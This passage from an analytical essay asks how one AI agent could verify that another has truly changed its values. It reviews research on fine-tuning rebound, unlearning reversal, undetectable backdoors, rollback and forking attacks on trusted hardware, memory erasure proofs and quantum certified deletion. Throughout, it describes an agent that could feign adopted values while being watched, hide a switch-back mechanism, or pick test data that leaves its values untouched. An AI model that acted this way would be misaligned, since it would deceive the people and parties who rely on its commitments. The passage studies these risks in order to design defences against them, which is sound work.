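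The formula also predicts that a change will wear off faster if the model learned it from very similar examples. Suppose that a is 0.9 and m is 0.1. If the model always chooses the same next word in safe answers, n is 1 and the rebound force is −0.89. If it chooses equally among four words, n is 0.25 and the force is only −0.215. (The numbers are invented.)

To test the prediction, the researchers trained models to be safe using four sets of examples, ranging from answers that all followed one template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

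This gives A another way to arrange a reversal. Without a hidden program, A could teach itself the new values from a narrow set of examples and let later learning erode them. B should therefore ask how A acquired its new values as well as what they are. If A wants to keep them, it could train itself on more varied examples to protect them and reassure B.

Huang and colleagues found a further problem by training models in three stages. They trained a model towards some behaviour, then in the opposite direction until its score was close to where it had started, and then towards the behaviour again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model learned in the third, although all the models began the third stage with about the same score. The pattern held for safe answers, broad misbehaviour, and positive and negative writing about films. In models that had once misbehaved broadly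 and now behaved well, a few steps of bad training brought the misbehaviour back.

The first stage therefore left a trace that was not visible in the models' behaviour at the start of the third stage. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this trace, because a pull towards a model's earliest training would not depend on how long the experiment's first stage lasted. The researchers advise auditors not to judge a model's alignment by its behaviour alone.

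A's original values correspond to the first stage and its change of values to the second. A might behave exactly like an agent that had always held the adopted values and still be much easier to train back to its original ones. B could test for this by training copies of both agents towards A's original behaviour and comparing how fast they learn. If A's copy learned much faster, B would have evidence that A's original values had left a trace. The comparison would also help B tell whether A's copy was recovering old behaviour or learning it afresh.

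The evidence for the theory is indirect because the researchers could not measure the two forces in models with billions of weights. Instead, they checked whether the models behaved as the theory predicts. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and the researchers leave open whether it holds at the scale of commercial training.

The choice of "unrelated" data can also change the result of a durability test. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and calculated how strongly each would change a model's weights. They then trained copies of the same safe model on different selections of 3,000. Before this training, 2.1 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from a Qwen model succeeded. The figure rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the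 strongest effect, 12.7 per cent after training on a random selection, and 5.8 per cent after training on examples with a middling effect.

The strongest examples also moved the model's answers closer to those it gave before alignment, as elasticity would predict. When Bach and colleagues looked for the same effect in the weights, they found only modest correlations, which they call preliminary. Whether or not elasticity is the explanation, B should choose the data for A's durability test and include some that are likely to disturb A's adopted values a lot. If A chooses the data, it can pick harmless examples that barely disturb those values.

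### Knowledge that comes back

Cheating barely returned after unrelated training, but other changes wear off much more easily. Developers sometimes use methods known as unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without training a new one. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested their own method and two earlier ones on a model that correctly answered 64 per cent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Each method lowered the score to about 30 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

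The researchers then trained the models for just 200 more steps, using eight passages at a time, and nearly all of the lost performance returned. With the two earlier methods, even training on general encyclopaedia articles restored it. The new method held up better against those articles, but it failed when the researchers used biology papers from a collection meant to exclude the hazardous material. The models were unlikely to have relearned the answers from such papers, so the unlearning had probably made most of the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it.

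If A's change of values were like this, A could pass every behavioural test on the day of the division and still return to its original values after a little reading on related subjects. B's test should therefore include material close to A's original aims. If A used to value inhabited planets, for example, B could train a copy of A on ordinary texts about ecology and see whether the old priorities return.

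McKinney and colleagues also found a way to restore part of the unlearning that takes little computation. A developer can subtract the original model's weights from those of the unlearned model, store the difference, and add it to the model again after any further training. With their unlearning method, this restored much of the unlearning even after training on the hazardous documents themselves. It works only if the developer still controls the weights.

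The changed A could protect its adopted values in the same way, by adding the stored difference to its weights whenever those values began to fade. But storing the difference would also create a risk, because anyone who could subtract it from A's weights just after the change would recover the original weights exactly.

### What durability tests leave out

All these experiments measure behaviour, which is only a proxy for values. A model that stops following hints may have learned to reason honestly, or just to ignore the kind of hints it saw in training. Similarly, A might carry out the joint projects in every test because it values them, or because it knows B is watching.

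Durability tests measure how easily a change wears off, which is different from how likely someone is to reverse it. Suppose one agent keeps its adopted values after training on 18,000 examples of its old behaviour, but its owner has a snapshot from before the change. Another agent would lose its adopted values after 200 steps of training, but nobody is able to train it and it has stopped learning. The first agent does far better in a durability test, yet someone relying on the adopted values would be safer dealing with the second, because the first agent's owner can restore the snapshot without any retraining. Reversal may be possible even without a snapshot. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that a model's original weights can sometimes be reconstructed from several fine-tuned versions of it.

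A good result is more useful if retraining would be expensive compared with what someone would gain from it. The additional training in the unlearning experiment used 1,600 passages, which would cost almost nothing compared with the value of a galaxy. Even if a method like PEARL made retraining a thousand times as expensive, the cost would probably still be trivial by that comparison. B also learns only the cost of the cheapest method it tried, and someone who wants to restore A's original values may know a cheaper one.

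Hidden behaviour is a separate difficulty. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours in certain simple kinds of model cannot be found even with full access to the model.

The test may also create a danger. If B trains a copy of A until its original values return, the copy might want A's share. The parties would have to keep the copy isolated and delete it after the test.

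### Reading the agent directly

If B could read A's values from its internal workings, it would not have to infer them from behaviour. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the 2020 analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives several reasons to doubt that this will be possible. Most progress in AI has come from training larger systems in richer environments, without much understanding of how they think. The results may be as messy as brains, rather than the elegant designs that early writing on AI safety often assumed other systems could easily check. Two AI systems might also lack anything like the shared evolutionary history that helps humans understand one another.

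Dividing an agent into separate modules might make it easier to read, but according to the analysis, this probably wouldn't be enough. The modules of a capable agent would probably depend on one another so much that the agent could use apparently trustworthy ones for underhanded purposes. A much more capable system might inspect the agent better, but it would probably still have to rely partly on the agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and running it might cost more than the deals were worth.

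The analysis uses a nematode worm with only 302 neurons to illustrate the difficulty. Researchers have mapped the connections between the neurons but, after years of work, still can't explain most of what the neurons do. A commenter doubts that the example fits, because researchers don't have the strengths of the connections. The objection seems fair, since an inspector with A's weights could run A and observe the results, while nobody can simulate the worm from the map alone.

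Another commenter suggests a test that uses this. Two AI systems of roughly human intelligence might not understand each other's internal workings, but each could simulate the other in invented situations, such as one where it could betray its partner. For B, this has an advantage over both reading A's weights and continuing A's training, because B could simulate A in a situation where the division has already happened and A seems to have the galaxies. However, the simulation would have to convince A, and it would leave out any switch-back mechanism that A had hidden outside itself.

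According to the analysis, if being readable helps an agent make profitable deals, AI systems will have a reason to redesign themselves so that others can understand them. Early systems might then be bad at making credible commitments and later ones much better. The commenter who objected to the worm is more optimistic. He thinks one large neural network may be able to verify another's commitments, since scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. He once thought this would matter little in practice, because an agent could modify itself or build a successor after the inspection. He now thinks verification may be enough in some situations if the agent commits beforehand, for instance through a blockchain, to using the network that others have inspected.

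His condition is the important part for B, because even a perfect inspection covers only the network inspected. B also needs assurance that A will keep running that network and no other.

Current practice gives more support to the sceptics. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that severe misalignment it has not detected is very unlikely to affect its models' behaviour in general. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. But it also cautions that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

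In October, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report, so the researchers did not test the models themselves.

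Anthropic trained these models and has their weights, their training data and records of how its staff use them. B would probably know much less about A, and would need to predict A's values far into the future as well as discover what they are now. B also could not rely on A having limited capabilities, since an agent that can rewrite its own values and make use of a galaxy would be far more capable than the models METR considered.

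## Preventing and detecting rollback

Even if B has inspected A and trusts its adopted values, A's owner could later restart A from a copy saved before the change. B therefore needs assurance that the machine in control of A's share will keep running the changed agent. Cloud computing customers face a similar problem, because they run programs on machines whose owners could restart those programs from old data. Nobody designed the systems below to hold an agent to its values, so applying them to A is the author's inference.

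### Attestation, sealed state and counters

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. It can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which program it is running. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes how someone who knows what the program should be sends a challenge, and the environment returns a cryptographic proof that matches both the program and the hardware. If B picks a new challenge each time, A's owner can't answer with an old proof.

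An attestation normally covers the program as it was when it started. But A's values may lie in weights that the program loads from disk and updates as A learns. The same program could then run with either the original or the adopted values, and B couldn't tell which from the attestation alone.

The disk is a weak point because the owner controls it. Protected memory loses its contents when the program stops, so the program has to save its state to disk. It first seals the state, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same processor can obtain. The owner can't read a sealed file or change it unnoticed, but can keep old ones. If the owner supplies an old file at the next restart, it will pass the program's checks because it is genuine.

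The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up and that survives a power cut. The program raises the counter at every update and saves the new number with the state. For example:

| Event | Values in the file | Number in the file | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saves its state before the change | Original | 41 | 41 |
| A adopts new values | Adopted | 42 | 42 |
| A learns something and saves again | Adopted | 43 | 43 |
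| The owner restarts A from the oldest file | Original | 41 | 43 |

At the restart, the program decrypts the file, finds the number 41, reads 43 from the counter and stops. The owner can't change the 41 to 43 without breaking the seal, and can't lower the counter.

The counter shows that a state is the latest one, but not that it contains the adopted values. A switch-back mechanism hidden inside A could restore the original values as an ordinary update and save the result as number 44. An owner with permission to install new versions could do the same. B therefore has to check which updates the program allows and who can authorise them.

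B also needs A's share to depend on this particular machine. For instance, the equipment in A's galaxies might accept commands only if they are signed with a key that exists only inside the protected program. An old version of A running on another computer would not have the key.

The owner could also start several instances of the program at once, which Brandenburger and colleagues call a forking attack. B might then examine one instance of A while another studies material that restores its original values. Keyfort, a set of tools presented in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026), counts the running instances and by default allows only one.

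*Chimera* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments can't by themselves guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues write in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that Intel's early version included counters but most newer environments do not, so the counter has to come from a separate chip or service.

### Crashes, worn-out counters and new hardware

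A crash can look like a rollback. Suppose A's program raises the counter to 44 and the power fails before the program saves the new state. The newest file is then numbered 43, just as it would be if the owner had held back a later one. If the program stops whenever the numbers differ, a power cut alone could leave nobody able to manage A's share.

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving a sealed note of each update before making the update official. After a crash, the software compares the note with the official record. If the record still ends at 43, the software discards the note. If the record has reached 44 and matches the note, the software finishes the update.

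An attacker might also crash the machine repeatedly to prepare several candidates for state 44 and then choose among them. Burke and colleagues prevent this by raising the counter by two after every crash, a technique from an earlier system called Ariadne. A machine that crashed at 43 resumes at 45, so any candidate prepared for state 44 is useless.

Counters can also be slow, and some wear out. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compare several kinds:

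| Counter | Updates before it wears out | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Built into Intel's early environment | 1.05 million | 80–250 milliseconds |
| Trusted platform module, a separate security chip | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 milliseconds |
| Protected block in flash storage | About 4.3 billion | About 20 milliseconds |
| ROTE, a service run on four servers | No limit | 1–3 milliseconds |

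At one update a second, Intel's counter would last 12 days and the flash counter 136 years. Both are short for an agent that might spend its share over millions of years.

To save time, Hartono and colleagues let a program group several updates under one counter increase. For a moment, the owner can then undo the latest group without detection. They also let the program wait until the counter covers everything it has saved. B should insist that A wait for this confirmation after changing its values and before the parties divide the resources.

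Replacing worn-out hardware is also a problem, because a counter normally belongs to one machine. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that moving a program to another machine therefore requires a procedure involving a trusted party. Otherwise the owner could use the move to restart the program from an old state with a new counter.

In Wilde and colleagues' procedure, the new machine first prepares an inactive instance of the program. The old instance stops and exports its state, encrypted with a temporary key. The new instance loads the state but waits to use it until the old machine has destroyed the old instance. If a message is lost at the wrong moment, the system raises an alarm and may leave neither instance running, which is safer for B than leaving both running.

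Wilde and colleagues tested this on small computer boards. A move interrupted the program for less than 0.7 seconds for states of up to 16 kilobytes, and for 3.7 seconds for a state of one megabyte. At 3.7 seconds per megabyte, moving a 100-gigabyte AI model would take a little over four days, although data-centre hardware would be much faster. The counter added less than 2 per cent to the time needed to read or save a small state.

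The trusted party need not take part in every move. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the trusted party checks each machine once, when the machine joins, and the machines carry out later moves without it.

### Keeping the record elsewhere

Jin and colleagues keep the official record on separate protected servers, so that restoring an AI agent's old files does not also restore an old record. In experiments close to B's problem, they gave an agent a memory file that allowed an outside company to review code, then updated the file to forbid this for confidential work. An attacker restored the older file, and the researchers asked the agent to send confidential code to the authorised reviewer.

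The unprotected agent sent the code to the outside company in all ten trials. Five other defences failed in at least seven trials out of ten. Most of them look for suspicious content or check that a record is authentic, but the old file looked harmless and was authentic. With the separate record, the agent never leaked the code, and its programming tasks took only 2 to 7 per cent longer.

This is good evidence that rollback protection can work for today's AI agents. But the protection covered the agent's tools and memory, not the model's weights, and Jin and colleagues assume that the agent is not an adversary. A may satisfy that assumption after its change and still contain something it planted beforehand.

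The low overhead also depends on how often the agent saves its state. Jin and colleagues build on Nimble, a record-keeping system. *Rollbaccine* (2025) reports a method that was 208 times as fast as Nimble in a test of file operations when neither could delay its safety checks.

B could keep a record too. Brandenburger and colleagues have a program's users store a small summary of what they have seen. If the owner shows two users different histories, it can never bring them back to a common history without one of them noticing. In a test, the program ran at 72 to 98 per cent of its normal speed with this method. But the method works only while the users keep contacting the program, which B could hardly do from another galaxy. A record kept inside A's galaxy would be easier to reach, but A's owner might control every machine that stores it.

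A public blockchain could hold the record instead, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites work showing that developers often connect protected programs to blockchains incorrectly.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack, TEE.fail, that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. In three minutes, the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the core of the operating system. A's owner would have access to both the hardware and the operating system, and much more time. An owner who extracted the processor's signing key could also forge attestations, so B would receive evidence that looked perfect but described a program that wasn't running.

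### Commitments built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware for international agreements on AI. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip and can block forbidden uses. If someone interfered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

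The proposal would let an owner bind its chips to a set of rules for a fixed term, with no early release, and the chips could prove to others that the commitment existed. For example, A's owner might commit the machines that control A's share to run only the version of A that B had inspected.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why such promises need the ability to disable a chip. To verify what a chip has already done, it is enough that tampering leaves visible signs, but a promise about the future is worth little if the owner can break the enclosure and keep using the chip. Disabling the chip would deter A's owner only if it held something irreplaceable, such as the key to A's galaxies.

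A suitable rule is hard to write. Petrie and colleagues say that verifying in practice what goals a developer trained a model to follow is still an open problem, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals. A rule requiring the exact weights that B had inspected would prevent A from learning by changing its weights. If the rule allowed such learning, the chips would have to distinguish it from a gradual return to A's original values, which brings back all the difficulties of testing.

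When the term ends, the owner is free again. To avoid a gap, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties also promise to renew their commitments some time before they expire. With ten-year terms and renewal due after eight, a missed renewal would give B two years' warning. They also suggest that parties who want matching commitments take turns, each binding a few chips at a time. If A and B had 100 chips each and bound ten at a time, neither would be more than ten chips ahead of the other.

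A warning would do little for B if A already had its whole share. The owner could also wait for a ten-year term to end, since that is only 1/100,000 of the time A's galaxies will be useful if they last a million years.

Much therefore depends on who decides whether to renew. The changed A would have good reason to renew, because the commitment protects what it now values. But if its owner decides, B has assurance only until the term ends. The rules could instead make the chips stop working, or limit them to a few basic uses, unless the owner renews.

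The enclosures would have to be much better than current hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that checks built into AI chips face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Agreeing to forget

Protection against rollback could also make it credible that an agent has forgotten something. Without this protection, an agent could delete a memory and later recover it from an old file.

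Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study what bargainers could gain by forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and suggest that AI systems could achieve the same effect inside trusted execution environments. In their main bargaining example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug that he thinks the seller values at $2,000. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects the other may be too stubborn to compromise, so both hold out for a while to seem stubborn, and the delay leaves both worse off.

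Suppose only the buyer has the pill, and the seller sees him take it. The buyer remembers the offers but no longer knows how long the two have been bargaining. The seller can't build a reputation for stubbornness by waiting, because the buyer won't remember the wait. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller gives in and accepts $4,000.

Forgetting can also take the place of a promise. In another example, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, she charges 0.3 and then doubles the price if the customer bought. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if willing to pay at least 0.6. The shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If she is known to forget the customer overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days and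 earns an average of 0.5 in total.

Credible forgetting could also help with dividing resources. If A inspected B's values itself, A might learn which values to adopt. A protected program could instead inspect B, report only whether B had been honest, and forget the rest. A might still guess B's values from other evidence.

Schlegel and Sun assume that the other side can see the agent forget and that the agent can't recover the memory. They acknowledge that an AI system could keep hidden copies unless the technology prevents it, and that attackers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by observing timing and patterns of memory use. An AI system in the rug buyer's position would also have to have no access to clocks or logs that show how long it has been bargaining.

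### Mistakes that nobody can correct

If B can make it impossible for A to return to its earlier states, nobody can use those states to repair a faulty modification. OpenAI found serious problems with a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it and could restore the previous version. If A had destroyed its earlier states to reassure B, a similar mistake in A's modification might affect whole galaxies.

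Suppose the modification has a chance q of going wrong and making A's share worthless to everyone. In the joint-projects example, A can then expect 0.54(1 − q) by its original values, and B can expect 0.94 − 0.54q. Each would get 0.5 without the deal. A should therefore refuse an irreversible change if q is above about 7 per cent, while B would still gain if q were as high as about 81 per cent. B may therefore want a stricter lock than A can safely accept.

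Petrie and Aarne describe a similar drawback in their proposal. Chip owners might want a guarantee that some basic uses will remain available whatever rules the authorities later adopt. But if someone found a security flaw in the software for those uses, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

One compromise is Petrie and Aarne's design, in which a chip could accept an update only if a required number of named parties had signed it, with stricter requirements for bigger changes. If A, B and three neutral parties each had one signature and an update needed four, neither A nor B alone could force or block a change. With a veto, B could demand payment before letting A repair a fault. The signatories would also have to be close to A, since a request to another galaxy could take millions of years.

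### Rollbacks that leave a record

Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, prevents secret rollbacks but lets authorised people return to an earlier version openly. A separate trusted program makes every change and keeps the log, so the software in use can't rewrite its own history.

Rebound performs a rollback by creating a new state. If A's state 43 turns out to be faulty and its owner wants to return to state 42, the system creates state 44 with the contents of state 42, raises the counter, and records the source of the contents and the reason for the change. It can also record who requested the rollback. Someone with authority can order a rollback for bad reasons, but can't hide it from an auditor who checks the log.

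The system can also add a permanent mark, called a tombstone, that bars a return to a particular version. A and B could bar state 41, which contains A's original values, and leave state 42 available. A could then recover from later faults but could not openly return to its original values. Restoring state 42 would not fix a fault in the adopted values themselves, because state 42 would contain the same fault.

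A tombstone also doesn't stop someone from submitting the original weights as a new update. An exact copy would be detectable from the log, which stores a digital fingerprint of each version's contents. But changing even one weight slightly would change the fingerprint, so B would still need a way to inspect new versions.

In tests on a system for releasing software, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5 per cent to complex ones. Like the stricter systems, it depends on sound hardware and a counter that nobody can reset.

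Even an authorised rollback can go wrong. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that a perfectly restored AI agent may combine memories, assumptions and outside events that never existed together. For example, if A returned to a state saved before it paid another party, it might pay again. Its owner would need to compare the restored state with what had happened since it was saved.

B gets less assurance if A's rollback is auditable than if it is impossible, because an audit reveals a reversal without preventing it. The audit record is useful only if B receives it in time and can respond, perhaps by stopping later payments. A's owner could also cut off communication. B might treat a missing report as a warning, but it couldn't tell a reversal from a broken transmitter.

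For many bargains, an open record with a ban on restoring the original version still seems better than a complete lock. A can then correct most later mistakes, and B loses little protection, because a lock that allows A to learn also depends on someone inspecting the updates.

None of these methods controls what happens on other machines. If A ever ran outside protected hardware, its owner may have an ordinary copy of its original weights that will run almost anywhere. Starting that copy would not change the counter or the log on A's machine, and a tombstone would not affect it. The copy would lack the key to A's share, but it might steal the key or persuade the changed A to make a deal. Petrie and colleagues say their chips could prove that a model's weights had never left a given group of devices, but this would help only if A had been on such devices from the start. Otherwise, B needs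 evidence that the old copies no longer exist.

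## Proving that old copies have been deleted

It is easy for A to delete an old copy of itself but hard to show B that it has kept no others. As Goyal and Raizes point out in *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025), a perfect copy of ordinary data leaves no evidence. If A's owner copies A's original weights onto a second disk, the first disk is unchanged. The owner could then destroy the first disk in front of B and still have the weights.

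Encryption doesn't solve this. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) notes that an untrusted server can keep an encrypted file forever and read it if someone later leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

Cryptographers can, however, prove some narrower claims. A device can show that it has overwritten its memory, and someone who holds information in quantum form can show that they have destroyed it. The works below don't discuss agents that change their values, so their application to A and the calculations about A are the author's inferences.

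### Filling a device's memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) addresses how to remove malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors. An infected device may give a false report of what it contains, but its memory is limited. Forcing it to fill all of that memory with new data leaves no room for anything old.

In their simplest protocol, a verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device writes them over everything it has stored, then sends them back to the verifier. If the reply matches, the verifier knows that the old contents are gone and can send new software. The instructions for receiving and sending are in a small read-only part of the memory, which malicious software can't alter.

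Suppose the device has 1,000 bits of memory and a hidden program occupies 20 of them. The device can then store only 980 of the random bits and has to guess the other 20, with about one chance in a million of getting them all right. It can't compress the bits to save space, because they're random. More computing power wouldn't help either.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short code computed from the data and a key. The key is the last part of the random data, so the device has to keep everything until the end. If the code didn't need a key, the device could compute it as the data arrived and discard the data. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the code took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

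To save more time, the verifier can ask for a code that covers only some of the memory. Perito and Tsudik consider a device with 5,120 blocks of memory, 1 per cent of which still hold old data. By their formula, checking 512 random blocks would detect the old data about 99.4 per cent of the time, although they report 99.94 per cent.

The verifier can also replace the random data with an encrypted version of the new software, which looks random to a device without the key. Once the device has passed the test, the verifier sends the key. B could use this method to replace A's original version with the changed one in a single transfer.

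### Sending less data

An AI system has much more memory than a sensor. At 10 gigabits a second, a verifier could fill one terabyte in about 13 minutes, but a million terabytes would take 25 years.

Later protocols avoid this by sending a short random seed, from which the device generates the data itself. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs introduced the approach in 2011. The device computes a long series of labels, each of which depends on several earlier ones, and fills its memory with the final set. The verifier then asks for a few labels at random. If the device has discarded some of them to make room for something else, it must recompute them from a long chain of earlier labels, which causes a delay that the verifier can detect.

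The time their protocol needs grows with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory quadruples the time. Karvelas and Kiayias published a protocol in 2014 that scales better, but it guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

### Help from another machine

All these protocols assume that the device is isolated during the test. Otherwise, a second machine could store the random data and send the device the right answers while the device kept its old contents. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio so that it can communicate only with the verifier.

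In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands. He proposes using distance instead, and proves that no protocol can work if the helper could be right next to the verifier, but that one can if the helper has to be at least some minimum distance away.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into three protocols and calculates how likely a cheating device is to pass. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for one random block at a time and measures how long each answer takes. A distant helper may have unlimited computing power and may change the device's memory between questions, but its answers would arrive too late. Light travels 300 metres in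 a microsecond, so if the question and answer make the round trip within a microsecond, the answer must come from less than 150 metres away.

For example, suppose a device with 100 kilobytes of memory uses 6 kilobytes to hide malicious software. It can store the answers to at most 94 per cent of the questions, so its chance of passing 112 rounds is only about 0.1 per cent. (For the protocols that use a seed, this calculation assumes that the device never guesses.)

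If A's machine has one terabyte of memory, a hidden snapshot of 100 gigabytes takes up a tenth of it, and 66 rounds would reduce A's chance of passing the test to 0.1 per cent. A switch-back program might need only one megabyte, and the verifier would need almost seven million rounds to be equally sure of detecting it. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that 128 rounds over Bluetooth take about 10 seconds. At that speed, the test for the snapshot would take about 5 seconds and the test for the switch-back program about six days, although a data centre's network would be much faster.

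A data centre may also have thousands of machines within 150 metres of each other, and any of them could help the one under test. B would have to test them all together or disconnect each one before testing it. The verifier also has to be close to the machine, so B can't run the test from far away.

### Measurements on real devices

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three small devices. They set the timed protocols to 71 rounds, which guarantees the erasure of 90 per cent of the memory, with at most one chance in a thousand that a cheating device passes. The table gives the total time for six of the protocols on two of the devices, using the fastest version of each:

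| Protocol | Source of the data | Memory surely erased | Needs isolation | 2 KB on a slower device | 8 KB on a faster device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Verifier | All | Yes | 2.9 s | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Seed | All | Yes | 10.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Seed | 1/32 | Yes | 16.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Verifier | 90% | No | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
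| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | Seed | 90% | No | 31.1 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter labels | Seed | 90% | No | 18.3 s | 7.2 s |

The seventh protocol, by Karame and Li, took almost exactly as long as Perito and Tsudik's. Neither protocol has a formal proof of security.

Sending less data did not always save time. On the slower device, computing the labels took longer than receiving the random data. The faster device computed quickly, but its more complex Bluetooth software slowed communication. Gil-Pons and colleagues found no protocol that was best in every setting. They erased only a fixed block of each device's memory, so their results are about speed and don't show that any device was clean.

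The protocols that work without isolation leave up to a tenth of the memory unaccounted for. That may not matter on a sensor with a few kilobytes to spare, but a complete old version of A could fit in a tenth of a terabyte. Gil-Pons and colleagues estimate that a guarantee covering 99 per cent of the memory would take hundreds of rounds, which they consider inefficient for devices like the sensor.

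### Memory the test doesn't reach

Passing the test shows that a device's memory held the required data while the test ran. A's owner could have copied the original weights to another disk before the test, and could copy them back afterward. A monotonic counter might stop A's protected program from loading the old weights, but it wouldn't stop another computer from doing so.

The owner could also have added a memory chip that the verifier doesn't know about. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, and say it is easy to prove that software alone can't verify a device's contents if someone has. These protocols also don't protect against a laboratory that can recover overwritten data from physical traces. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the protocols are meant to remove malicious software, which doesn't require making the old data unrecoverable.

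### Certified deletion with quantum states

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare the problem to a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a safe but not the key, he can prove that he has given up the contents by returning the safe. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because he could have kept a copy.

Quantum information is different because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, a rule called the no-cloning principle. A sender can write a bit on a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, in either of two ways, called bases. Someone who reads the qubit in the same basis gets the right bit, but reading it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

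Bartusek and Khurana give a simple version of the scheme. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message 1 and prepares six qubits, choosing the bits and bases at random. One basis hides the message and the other checks for deletion:

| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Basis | Message | Check | Message | Check | Check | Message |

Qubits 1, 3 and 6 are in the message basis and contain an odd number of ones, so Alice flips her message from 1 to 0. With an even number, she would leave it unchanged. She sends Bob the qubits and an encrypted note containing the flipped message and the list of bases. If Bob had the key to the note, he could read the three message qubits and work out that the original message was 1.

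To delete the message instead, Bob reads all six qubits in the check basis and sends Alice the results. She accepts them if qubits 2, 4 and 5 give 0, 1 and 0. By then, Bob has destroyed the bits on the other three qubits, so he can't tell whether she flipped the message, even if he later gets the key.

Bob might try to cheat by reading all six qubits in the message basis, keeping the results and waiting for the key. He would then have to guess the three check bits, with one chance in eight of getting them all right. With 100 check qubits, he would have almost no chance. If he could clone the qubits, he could read one set in each basis and pass the check without losing the message.

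Alice has to keep the key secret until Bob has deleted the message. Broadbent and Islam explain that if he had the key earlier, he could decrypt the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid proof of deletion.

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) describes a laboratory demonstration of the protocol with single photons. The error rate was 0.96 per cent, far below the 11 per cent at which the method stops working. But nobody had yet built a full quantum memory that could store the photons until Bob decided what to do with them.

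### Cheaper deletion and tests for theft

Earlier schemes with the strongest standard guarantee needed many qubits for each bit of the message. If A's weights took up 100 gigabytes and each bit needed 128 qubits, A's owner would have to store about 100 trillion qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, or slightly over 800 billion qubits for A's weights.

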